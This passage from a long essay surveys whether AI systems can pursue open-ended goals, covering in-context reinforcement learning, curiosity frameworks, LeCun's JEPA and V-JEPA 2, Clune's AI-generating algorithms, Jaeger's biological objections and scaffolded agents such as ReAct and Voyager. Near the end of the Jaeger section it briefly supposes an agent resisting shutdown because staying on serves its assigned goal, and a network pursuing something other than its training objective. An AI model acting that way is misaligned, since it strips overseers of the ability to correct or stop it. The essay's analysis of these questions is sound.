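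One critic pointed out that ten years ago the same reasoning would have seemed to rule out a frozen network that could do eight hours of work on unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that such work isn't learning, because someone who had read two billion lines of code could do it by recombining what they already knew. He may be right, but his reply makes his view harder to test, since almost any success can be attributed to recombination. A fair test would need a subject that developers had kept out of the training data, and Byrnes has proposed such a test using linear algebra.

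### A sealed data center

Byrnes bases another thought experiment on Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center". Suppose the geniuses were people, sealed off from the outside world for the equivalent of 100 years with a virtual world to live in. They would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes asks whether a population of language models with frozen weights could do the same.

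Byrnes thinks not, and he argues from a smaller case. He is confident that a model given a large textbook on a field of science quite unlike anything in its training data couldn't understand the field well enough, from the text in its context, to criticize it and build on it. If he is right, the sealed models would get stuck soon after their first real discovery, because each new idea would reach them only as text in the context. He is much less sure about models sealed for only a minute, because people can't learn much in a minute either.

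Byrnes's argument depends mostly on his prediction about the textbook, which may be wrong. His thought experiment also demands more than some open-ended goals require. A maintenance agent could look after its project for many years without founding a science. One of his critics made a similar point about AI research, arguing that pretraining has already supplied most of the concepts and that plenty of the remaining useful work needs few new ones. The thought experiment is strongest against a frozen network whose goal keeps requiring ideas that nobody had when the network was trained.

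Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't grow into superintelligence. He also doesn't claim that every added learning procedure must fail. If software gathered a model's experiences and ran gradient descent on them, he would count that as continual learning, whether or not it worked well, because the updates would come from the added procedure. He doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. But when a reader cited a new theorem-proving system as evidence that they could, he replied that time would tell.

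### The dispute over Algorithm Distillation

DeepMind researchers had run something close to the Breakout experiment in 2022. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, proceeded as follows:

1. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved the whole history, from clumsy early attempts to skilled late ones.
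2. They trained a transformer to predict each action from the part of the history that came before it, using stretches long enough to cover several attempts.
3. They froze the transformer, gave it a new task and let its context fill up with its own attempts.

The loss in the second step is the one used in pretraining, with actions in place of tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

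Here $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action at step $t$ of task $n$, $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history before that step, and $o_t^{(n)}$ is the agent's current observation. Actions late in a history are better than earlier ones, so a network that predicts them accurately has to predict the improvement. Laskin and colleagues hoped the network would do this by learning the rule that produces the improvement.

One test world, Dark Room, is a nine-by-nine grid with an invisible goal. The agent knows its own position, has 20 steps per attempt and gets a reward only on the goal square, which stays in the same place between attempts. The frozen transformer explored, found goals it had not met in training and then returned to them. In a harder version, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. That version has 6,561 possible tasks, of which fewer than 2,000 appeared in training, and the transformer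 came close to the best possible score on mostly new ones. Its context had to cover two to four attempts before it learned nearly as well as possible. A transformer trained only on expert play failed to learn in most of the test worlds.

The transformer needed fewer attempts than the algorithm it had learned from, but the way its training data was produced makes this less impressive. In Dark Room, the original algorithm ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel, and each copy benefited from what the others found. Each copy's record therefore shows faster progress than it could have made from its own experience alone, and the transformer learned to match that pace. With enough practice, the original algorithm still ended up slightly ahead.

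*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation than a general learning algorithm. Tasks in Dark Room differ only in where the goal is, so an agent can do well by going to where an earlier attempt in the context ended with a reward, or wandering if none did. The same rule explains why training on expert play failed. Every expert attempt ends in a reward, so the network never sees what to do after a failure. According to the critique, the evidence would be far more convincing if a network trained on Dark Room could learn a different kind of task, such as collecting keys and opening boxes.

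Byrnes considers the whole line of research misleading because it rarely distinguishes between learning a skill from a teacher and learning how to learn. In his analogy, you watch a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game boss, then beat it yourself on your second try. You have learned how to beat that boss, but nothing yet suggests that you have become a better learner. He proposed ending the training records well before the teacher reaches its best play, then checking whether the student keeps improving past the point where the records end, as the teacher would have.

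Defenders can point to a bandit experiment from the original study. The rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time in the test. The frozen transformer did almost as well as the algorithm it had learned from, so it had not merely memorized which arms tend to give rewards. However, a simple rule such as "return to any arm that has given a reward" would also work after that switch. In the discussion of *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, one reader replied that the simple explanation might be right and that the network might still have learned some of the algorithm. These tasks are too easy to show whether it did.

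### Later tests

Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, ran an experiment close to the one Byrnes wants. They produced artificial learning histories by making a demonstrator act at random with a probability that began at 1 and fell steadily, so the history looked like that of an agent getting better. In one set of experiments they stopped lowering the probability early, so that even the best play in the histories earned only 40 or 50 per cent of what was possible.

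| World | Best play in the records | Frozen transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key and door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze (a 3D world with a hidden platform) | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The student clearly beat its teacher. In the two grid worlds, though, the teacher was a program that knew where the goal was but had random moves mixed in, so a student could do much better just by leaving those moves out. The student did have to find each new goal for itself, which is a real ability, and it learned to open the door even though the weakened teacher rarely reached it with the key. But it didn't invent a strategy that the teacher never had, which is what Byrnes is asking for.

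*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) gives better evidence that a frozen network can apply a learning rule to a new kind of task. The network trained on randomly generated decision problems with nine states each. It was then tested on a three-by-three grid where the agent has to walk around a cliff. Its training included no grids, and it received random numerical codes instead of coordinates. After 100 updates, all made in its context, it reached the goal in every attempt. It took 4.56 steps on average, compared with a best possible 4.50. SARSA, a standard algorithm related to the one in the deep Q-network, had the same average to two decimal places.

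A rule of thumb about returning to rewarded squares would not produce that match, so the result weakens any claim that frozen networks can only copy behavior. It does not weaken Byrnes's claim about scale, because a hundred updates on a problem with nine states is a far smaller case than millions of updates to a large network.

Attempts to scale up have so far given less clear evidence on this point. *Vintix II* (2026) describes a model trained on 209 control tasks in ten domains. In four of the domains it performed almost as well as its demonstrators from its first attempt, so most of what it needed for those tasks was already in its weights. Giving it 2,500 recorded steps from the task at hand raised its scores on the training tasks by an average of 4.1 per cent. This gain is useful but modest, and doing about as well as a demonstrator doesn't answer Byrnes.

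*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports a related weakness in earlier methods, which tend to reproduce the teacher algorithm's faults. One such fault is that many algorithms change their behavior slowly and cautiously by design. The paper proposes that the transformer also learn, in context, to predict how the environment responds to actions, and then plan with those predictions. The teacher's faults don't distort what the network learns about the environment, so planning can let it outperform the teacher.

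### Agents that learn from a stream of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who helped write "Reward is enough", reached a similar position from another direction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). As in the earlier paper, they doubt that a fixed body of human data can take a system beyond what people already know, and they want agents to produce new data by acting and seeing what happens. One of their examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated around 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking program.

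Silver and Sutton object that most language models work in short episodes. A user asks a question, the model answers, and little or nothing carries over to the next conversation. They want agents to have a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, as a person does. A health agent, for example, might track someone's sleep and exercise over many months and adjust its advice based on what works. Such an agent could accept a poor result today to get a better one next year.

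The rewards would come more from measurements of the world, such as a resting heart rate or an exam result, than from a person's opinion of each answer. If a user asked to get fitter, the system would choose which measurements to base the rewards on, and revise that choice if the user was unhappy. The agent would work out its own methods, but the goal would still come from the user.

The proposal fits the maintenance agent well. Its project supplies a stream of bug reports, test results and complaints, and some mistaken repairs lead to complaints only months later. An agent that starts afresh each morning can learn about those mistakes only if something has preserved the link between the repair and the complaint. But Silver and Sutton are proposing a research direction, and their paper has no experiment comparing an agent that learns this way with a frozen one that keeps good records.

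### What a curious agent would need

An agent that learns from experience must also choose which experiences to seek. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents do this badly, because they vary what they try without estimating which attempt would teach them most. They derive five requirements, which they call commitments, from earlier research on curiosity in reinforcement learning. They propose behavioral tests for the first four, and the table applies these tests to the maintenance agent.

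| Commitment | What the agent must do | Test on the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the world will respond to its actions | Before upgrading a library, it predicts which tests will fail, and someone checks |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the job because of what it observes | After seeing some upgrades, it predicts others better than a copy that saw none |
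| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for what they will reveal | Of two equally useful repairs it picks the more informative, and stops doing so when someone switches off the reward for learning |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned once the context is gone | Its predictions stay accurate after a context reset, but not if someone also erases its saved state |
| Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself what is worth predicting | None proposed |

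The third commitment needs care, because an agent that only seeks surprise can get stuck watching something like television static. Researchers therefore began to reward learning progress, the rate at which prediction errors fall, so that the agent gets no reward for watching static.

This framework comes closest to Byrnes on retention. The fourth commitment requires that the agent's predictions have improved and that the improvement still affects what it does later, so saving material isn't enough. Amayuelas and colleagues apply this requirement to Voyager, an agent that builds up a library of working programs, and to Reflexion, which stores comments on its own failures. Both save useful things, but neither scores its predictions about the environment or picks actions to improve those predictions.

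They concede that a frozen network might meet the first two commitments through in-context learning, since pretraining can supply the predictions and new observations in the context can make them more accurate. By itself it would fail the third, because the task drives its choice of action, and the fourth, because the gains disappear with the context. Which commitments a frozen network can meet may change. They cite an experiment by Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) in which a trained policy chose observations so that a frozen network would learn faster, although this worked only when the agent's actions didn't change the environment. An outside observer might not be able to tell if a large network did all of this internally, so they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in such systems.

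They are also less strict than Byrnes about where learning takes place, since they accept that it can happen in WorldLLM's written hypotheses. But they add that such memory can act only through a limited context, so large-scale learning may eventually need weight updates. Byrnes would go further and deny that such notes can hold a genuinely new way of thinking. A later section covers experiments that bear on this disagreement by comparing the two methods directly.

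The fifth commitment is the most relevant to goals that nobody assigned. Amayuelas and colleagues find no current system that fully meets it. AutoDiscovery, which looks for surprising patterns in data, comes closest. It picks its own questions without a stated research goal, but people choose the datasets. Even an agent that chose its own subject might be serving a goal that its designers gave it. If they built in a reward for learning progress, each question it took up, however unexpected, would be a subgoal of earning that reward. Such an agent could still keep finding new things to pursue for as long as it ran, which is a large part of what people mean by open-ended goals.

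These arguments all count against a network that is trained once and then learns only from its context, but not against continual training with a fixed architecture. The deep Q-network, for example, has the same layers and connections after a million rounds of Breakout as at the start, and only its weights are different.

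## The case that a different kind of system is needed

Other researchers think the network's design is the obstacle. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants agents that plan with a learned model of the world instead of predicting the next token. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, proposed an automatic search that chooses the architecture and the training as well as the weights. The biologist Johannes Jaeger and his co-authors go furthest and argue that no algorithm can have goals of its own.

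### An agent that plans before it acts

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and how they could plan over several time scales at once. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) pointed out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and that any house cat can plan complex actions. He thought AI still lacked memory, reasoning, knowledge of the world that doesn't come only from text, and hierarchical planning, which breaks a large task into smaller ones.

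LeCun's proposed agent predicts the results of several possible actions and takes the one with the best predicted result. It has six modules. The table lists the function LeCun (2022) gave each module in slides from April 2022 and applies it to the maintenance agent.

| Module | Function | On the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Reads the code, bug reports and test results |
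| World model | Predicts future states | Predicts what an upgrade will break |
| Cost | Scores how bad a state is | Counts failing tests |
| Actor | Finds the best sequence of actions | Compares possible repairs |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Records past repairs and how they turned out |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task | Switches from fixing bugs to checking security |

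The agent can also skip planning and react directly to what it perceives. Its cost module has a trainable part, the critic, and a hardwired part, which VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* compares to hunger, thirst, pain and fear in animals. The designers therefore still set the agent's ultimate goals, and planning supplies the subgoals.

The world model is the hardest module to build. A model that had to predict every pixel of a video would waste capacity on details that nobody can predict, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. LeCun proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) to avoid this. An encoder turns the video into a set of numbers called a representation, and the network learns to predict the representation of a missing part instead of its pixels. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun,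 2023) describes a hierarchical version of JEPA as the building block of the whole proposal.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a project from Meta that included LeCun, tested part of this idea on real robots. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. The software hid patches of each video, and training minimised

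$$\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the video with patches missing, $y$ is the complete video, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\bar{E}$ is a copy of the encoder whose weights slowly follow the original's. The vertical bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, which the software computes only for the hidden patches. The slow copy helps prevent the encoder from giving every video the same representation, which would make the prediction always perfect.

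The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and records of the arm's movements. The clips included failures as well as successes, and the training used no rewards or task labels. The predictor learned how a given arm movement changes the scene's representation.

To carry out a task, the system works as follows:

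1. A person supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns it, and the current camera image, into representations.
2. The software draws a large number of possible actions at random.
3. The predictor estimates the representation that each would lead to, and the software measures how far this is from the goal.
4. The software keeps the best candidates, draws new ones around their average, and repeats this several times.
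5. The arm carries out the first action of the resulting plan. The camera takes a new image and the search starts again.

The quantity measured in the third step is

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $a_{1:T}$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $s_k$ is the arm's current position, $z_k$ is the representation of the current image and $z_g$ is that of the goal. Suppose the hand should move 10 centimetres to the right, and the first candidates are −8, 2, 6 and 9 centimetres. If the software keeps the best two, it draws the next candidates around 7.5, which is already closer.

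The researchers tested the system in two labs that did not appear in its training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements without any search. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
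| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Planning probably explains only part of the gap, because the two systems also differed in their training data and in how they represent images. A second comparison is more informative about the JEPA idea. In one lab, the team ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a model that generates video. The search took four minutes per action, and the robot never completed a pick-and-place task. With V-JEPA 2, the search covered ten times as many candidates in 16 seconds per action, and the robot succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with cups and 50 per cent with boxes.

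These tasks are a long way from open-ended goals. For picking and placing, people supplied three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system worked toward each picture in turn for a fixed number of steps (4, 10 and 4), so it did not find its own subgoals. In the comparison with Cosmos, it planned only one action ahead. Assran and colleagues explain that prediction errors build up over longer plans and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten options at each step, an 18-step task has $10^{18}$ possible plans. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well throughout.

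Hierarchical planning is supposed to solve this problem, but V-JEPA 2 did not test it. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, highlights V-JEPA 2's ability to plan for robots without training on the specific task. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) examines the more basic question of when LeJEPA, a newer JEPA variant, learns a world model.

### LeCun's design also has a fixed architecture

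The system LeCun proposes is fairly close to a fixed network trained by adjusting its weights, although his proposal may look like a rejection of the claim that such a network can pursue open-ended goals. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that every module is assumed to be differentiable, so gradients can pass through it. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, gradient descent trains every module except the actor and the hardwired cost, and the trained modules are all deep neural networks. The configurator may adjust the parameters of other modules to suit a task, but this doesn't change the system's layout.

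V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers, and their weights stayed frozen while the robots worked. The planning search was an ordinary program running around them, much like scaffolding. The best robot evidence for LeCun's approach therefore comes from frozen networks of fixed design with a planning program added.

He objects to language models. He doubts that learning mostly from text teaches a network enough about the world, and he wants an explicit search before each important action. Someone can accept both points and still think that a fixed architecture is enough. A network might also learn to plan internally, without a separate module, a possibility that a later section considers.

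The objection is also weaker for software than for robotics. The maintenance agent can check a repair by running the tests on a copy of the project, so it doesn't always need to predict the result. A world model would help most where trying something is slow or can't be undone, such as changing the format of a customer's only database.

### Searching for the architecture as well

LeCun still expects people to design the modules. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) calls this kind of work the manual path, in which researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence and then have to combine them into one machine. He lists dozens of candidates, from types of memory to methods of exploration, and expects that many more are undiscovered. Combining them is hard because one version of a building block may work well with some of the others and badly with the rest. The successful attempts he knew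 of had combined roughly six to thirteen building blocks.

His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn as much as possible automatically, starting from scratch. It rests on what he calls three pillars:

- A search over architectures, in which a program proposes network layouts, trains them and keeps the ones that do well.
- A search over learning algorithms, so that people don't have to specify how the system learns.
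- Automatic generation of environments, so that the system always has something suitable to learn from.

Clune's first argument comes from the history of machine learning. Researchers in computer vision first wrote the rules for recognizing images by hand. They then designed features, such as detectors for edges and textures, and let a program learn how to use them. From around 2012 they had enough data and computing power to train the whole system, which worked better. Clune expects learning to replace the hand-designed parts of machine learning in the same way. When he wrote, an architecture found by automatic search held the record on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition.

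Clune's second argument is that an approach like this has already worked once: Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, produced the human mind. This shows that a search not limited to weights can produce general intelligence, but not that a search over weights alone must fail. Evolution also used what he calls unfathomable amounts of computation. He thought the automatic path was more likely to reach general intelligence first, although he was very uncertain and wanted researchers to pursue both paths.

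Clune challenges the assumption that people can find the right architecture, learning rule and tasks. The finished agent could still have a fixed architecture, because a search could end with a network that has one. He also observes that the same ability can be built into the architecture or learned. For example, engineers can add a component that rotates or rescales an image before the network analyses it, or a recurrent network can learn to do this without any change to its architecture.

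Progress since then has been uneven across the three pillars. Automatic search has not taken over the choice of architecture for large language models, which still mostly use the human-designed transformer. The second pillar has produced clear successes on a limited scale, including the bandit networks and AdA. AdA is also a partial success for the third pillar, since an automatic curriculum chose its tasks, although within a world that people had built. Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding (covered in the next section) extend the search to the software around the network.

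The earlier results suggest that the second and third pillars matter more than the first, at least for small tasks. Duan and colleagues' bandit network fell short because of its training, not its architecture. The evidence from AdA is more mixed, since both its network size and its tasks seem to have limited it, and more varied environments would improve only the tasks.

For the maintenance agent, users and changing libraries keep supplying new problems, so nobody needs to generate its environment. Clune's third pillar matters more for an agent that must keep finding new things to do after outside problems run out.

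### Goals that come from staying alive

Clune looks to evolution for a method that computers could copy. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, think computers can't copy the essential part of evolution. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies their argument to language models and calls the chance that one will achieve natural agency "almost infinitesimally small".

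The argument starts from the living cell. A cell makes its own proteins, and some of those proteins are enzymes that help make the next ones. The cell also makes its membrane, which keeps the conditions inside suitable for this work. Every essential part depends on the others and helps produce them. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. A cell that stops producing itself dies, so food and poison matter to it whether or not it is aware of anything.

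The argument about goals has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system has goals of its own only if something matters to it.
2. Things matter to a system because it has to keep producing and maintaining itself.
3. An algorithm does neither. People provide its instructions, its data, its objective and its hardware, and they can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting how well it runs.
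4. Therefore an algorithm has no goals of its own, and acts only on behalf of someone who does.

A separate argument concerns novelty. It relies on affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that the surroundings present to an agent. An engine block was made to drive a car. It can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. According to Roli and colleagues:

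1. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, and one use doesn't follow logically from another.
2. An algorithm works by deduction from objects, properties and operations that its designers have defined, explicitly or implicitly.
3. Therefore an algorithm cannot discover a truly new use. It can only recombine what it started with.
4. Open-ended evolution, and the ability to improvise, require the discovery of new uses, so algorithms can't achieve them.

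They illustrate this with LEGO. The bricks allow a huge number of constructions, and an unlimited number if someone keeps adding bricks, but all of these follow from how the bricks fit together. With sticky tape and a cutter, a child can join and reshape bricks in ways the original system doesn't allow. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, make the same point mathematically, arguing that set theory doesn't apply to affordances and so can't be the basis for predicting evolution.

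They think the argument also applies to a robot in the real world. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and has sharp corners, and that it can slide the block to the left. But it has no way to know that the first discovery will help and the second won't. If the solution takes several such discoveries, the robot can't tell that it is getting closer until it succeeds.

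*A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes systems that adapt by changing parameters within a fixed space from living things, which can also change the space itself, for example by evolving new senses or new ways to act. Training a neural network with a fixed architecture is a clear case of the first kind of adaptation.

### Can an algorithm find something new?

A fixed system can have an enormous range of behaviour. For example, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about $10^{470}$ different passages of 100 tokens. But this range is not enough to answer Roli and colleagues, who already accept that the number of combinations may be unlimited. A program's ability to surprise its makers is not enough either because, as they point out, a chess program's moves can be surprising and still follow from its rules. Even *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*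 (2025), which connects autonomous behaviour to the impossibility of predicting some computations, agrees with Jaeger that AI lacks real agency.

A better reply is that in a neural network, the designers define the basic elements, which are pixels or tokens, and training forms the categories. Nobody gave V-JEPA 2's encoder a list of objects, for example. A program whose basic elements were categories such as "paperweight" and "engine block" might well be unable to get beyond them. Pixels and tokens needn't limit a network in this way, just as ordinary words can describe cracking a coconut on an engine block.

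Roli and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, saying that even in deep learning, the designers decide which variables the data contain and what counts as success. This is true, but a camera image or a page of text leaves out much less than a list of categories does. The designers' choice of what counts as success is a good reason to doubt that the system's goals are its own, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can find new ways to achieve them.

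*Emergence of Organisms*, a 2020 paper, describes a robot that sweeps a floor with bumps near its charging sockets. The robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps, which lets it reach the sockets faster. If its training continued and rewarded quick charging, gradient descent could strengthen movements that use the dent, even though no part of the program represents dents. The robot would then be exploiting a new opportunity, but its goal would still be the one it was given.

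The coconut example is also less convincing once the robot has learned something about the world. A network that can predict the effects of hitting things with hard objects doesn't need to test every property at random. Jaeger and his co-authors could answer that this knowledge was already implicit in the training data. But people who improvise also rely on what they have learned, and if any use of earlier knowledge rules out a discovery, it is hard to say what would count as one. Byrnes's argument about recombination has the same weakness.

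The novelty argument also seems to rule out too much. If fixed basic rules prevented real novelty, organisms would not be capable of it either, because a cell consists of a fixed list of chemical elements that obey fixed laws. Jaeger answers that physical laws don't fully determine how a living system develops, and that not every physical process is a computation. Many philosophers and scientists would dispute this, but the argument depends on it, because if an algorithm could reproduce everything a cell does, no behaviour would be unique to organisms.

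Jaeger supports his position with the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued mathematically that no formal model can capture everything a living system might do. But Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-producing systems and rewrite their own rules. Roli and colleagues compare Rosen's result to Gödel's proof that number theory is incomplete, and note that number theory still works for nearly every problem. They add that people can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it missed. So even if Rosen was right, the limit might never affect an agent that maintains software.

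Two of Roli and colleagues' other claims depend on which version of the agent they mean. They say that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so no action comes from the system's own history. A reader quoted in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a forum discussion, replied that a language model has plenty of history in its weights and its context. Two copies of the maintenance agent that have worked on different projects may well respond differently to the same bug report. The second claim is about changing the space of possibilities. A frozen network can't add a new input to itself, but an agent with a command line can write a program that monitors the project in a new way and then read the results. The objection in *A Matter of Time* is therefore much stronger against the network alone than against a scaffolded one.

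### Does having a goal require self-maintenance?

Most of these replies do not refute the argument about goals, because it concerns where goals come from. Its weakest point is the second premise, that things matter to a system only because it must maintain itself.

Under the predictive definition of goal-directed behaviour, the maintenance agent can have the goal of making the tests pass whether or not it builds its own hardware. Jaeger partly agrees, since he allows that algorithms can have purposes and a certain degree of autonomy, but he denies that those purposes are the algorithm's own. His objection therefore does not apply to the pursuit of assigned goals and their subgoals, including goals with no end point.

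Jaeger's premise needs more support than he gives it when applied to self-originated goals. People spend years on proofs and paintings that do nothing to keep them alive, and some risk their lives for a cause. Jaeger says that most self-sacrifice in nature benefits relatives or other members of the species, and he treats human suicide as an exception. Perhaps organisms could develop such interests only because they are alive, but that wouldn't show that goals can't arise in other ways.

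It is also unclear what it means for a goal to come from outside a system. An animal didn't choose the drive to survive that natural selection gave it, just as a network doesn't choose the training that shapes its goals. Jaeger can point out that an organism's own activity keeps it in existence, whereas people choose a network's training objective. That difference is real, but it is less clear why it should settle whether a goal belongs to the system. A network might also end up pursuing something other than its training objective, and the evidence for this is in a later section.

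Roli and colleagues raise the possibility that no experiment could distinguish true agency from a good enough imitation. They answer that their account explains more about living things, including how organisms repair themselves, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested these basic abilities in a laboratory. Explaining more may be a good reason for biologists to adopt the account. But for someone who wants to predict what an AI agent will do, an imitation that behaves the same way is just as important.

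Jaeger considers it extremely unlikely that an AI system will escape our control and pursue aims that conflict with ours, partly because algorithms have no drive to preserve themselves. But an agent could resist being switched off without such a drive, because staying on can help it achieve a goal it was assigned.

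## The case that the agent is the model plus its scaffolding

In the robot trials with V-JEPA 2, the networks made predictions and an ordinary program did the rest. Language-model agents divide the work in a similar way, which suggests that we should judge the whole system instead of the network alone. On this view, the agent pursuing the goal is the model together with the software that runs it, its tools and its stored files.

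### From predicting text to acting

A language model that produces the words "run the tests" has not run anything, because some other program has to read the words and carry them out. A language model is also stateless, as Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, point out, meaning that it retains nothing from one call to the next. Scaffolding deals with both problems by running a loop:

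```
repeat:
    context = read(state)                   # goal, history, notes
    output  = model(context)                # weights stay frozen
    result  = run_tool(output)              # for example, run the tests
    state   = store(state, output, result)
until output is "finish" or the step limit is reached
```

On the maintenance agent's first pass, the context might contain a bug report, and the model writes a command to search the code for the error message. The software runs the search and stores the three lines it finds. On the second pass, the model takes those lines as input and writes a command to open the file they came from.

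Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop its usual form, building on an earlier robot system called Inner Monologue. They let the model write thoughts as well as actions. A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no result. It only makes the context longer:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the context at step $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ is the thought. If the model writes "find the lamp, then take the paper to it" at the first step, that plan is still in its context at the tenth.

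The model was PaLM-540B, a frozen Google model with 540 billion weights, and its prompt contained a few worked examples. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, it completed 71 per cent of the test games with the best of six prompts that included thoughts. With the best prompt that left them out, it completed 45 per cent and often lost track of what it had done. An agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task completed 37 per cent.

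*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation, attributing the success in ALFWorld to worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks. It found that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could spoil the result. The thoughts may therefore have mattered less than Yao and colleagues believed. The critique doesn't affect the more basic point that the loop lets a model act at all, since the version without thoughts used the same loop.

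### Where the goal, the memory and the stopping rule are

Sumers and colleagues describe language agents using a scheme from cognitive architectures, older AI programs that modelled human problem solving with separate memories and a decision loop. Working memory holds whatever the current decision needs, including the active goals. Long-term memory holds past events (episodic), facts (semantic) and know-how (procedural). A decision procedure, the agent's main program, chooses what to do next. A stopping rule would fit most naturally in the decision procedure, since the scheme has no separate place for it.

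| Item | Place in the scheme | On the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Working memory | "Maintain this project", which the software puts into the context at each call |
| Past events | Episodic memory | A log of earlier repairs |
| Facts | Semantic memory | The note about the Windows variable |
| Know-how | Procedural memory | The ability to read code, in the weights, and a script that runs the tests, in a file |
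| Stopping rule | Decision procedure | Code that ends a session when the tests pass or the budget runs out |

Only one row involves the weights. The stopping rule ends a session but leaves the goal in place, so the software can restart the loop when the next bug report arrives.

To decide whether a file is part of the agent, Sumers and colleagues suggest asking who controls it and how closely it depends on the agent's other parts. Wikipedia belongs to the environment because other people can change it, but an offline copy that only the agent can edit may count as its memory. By this test, the maintenance agent's private notes are part of the agent, while the project's code, which people also edit, is part of the environment.

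*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls the scheme the standard reference for agent memory but criticises it for storing facts and events under the same rules. A fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, but the memory of one user's complaint should fade unless it is part of a pattern. An agent that runs for years would need a rule like this, or old complaints would crowd out useful facts.

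### Voyager in Minecraft

Minecraft is a computer game with no fixed ending, in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, connected a frozen GPT-4 to it. The model received descriptions in text and acted by writing programs. Voyager works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the agent's inventory, surroundings and past successes and failures, and proposes a task that should be new but not too hard. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum.
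2. The software searches a library of earlier programs and puts the five most relevant into the context.
3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, and the software runs it in the game.
4. Error messages and reports from the game go back to GPT-4, which revises the program. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete.
5. If it is, the program joins the library. After four failed rounds, the agent asks for another task.

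Programs in the library can call one another. For example, the program for fighting a zombie can first run the one for making a sword.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. It made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds on average, compared with 92 for AutoGPT, a popular agent that splits a goal into subgoals. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one run out of three. These comparisons somewhat favor Voyager, because the other agents were not designed for Minecraft and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them.

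Removing parts of the system gives a better idea of what each one contributed.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Random tasks in place of the curriculum | 93% fewer items |
| No check on whether a task was complete | 73% fewer items |
| No skill library | Progress levelled off, and no run produced a diamond tool |
| GPT-3.5 writes the programs instead of GPT-4 | GPT-4 had found 5.7 times as many items |

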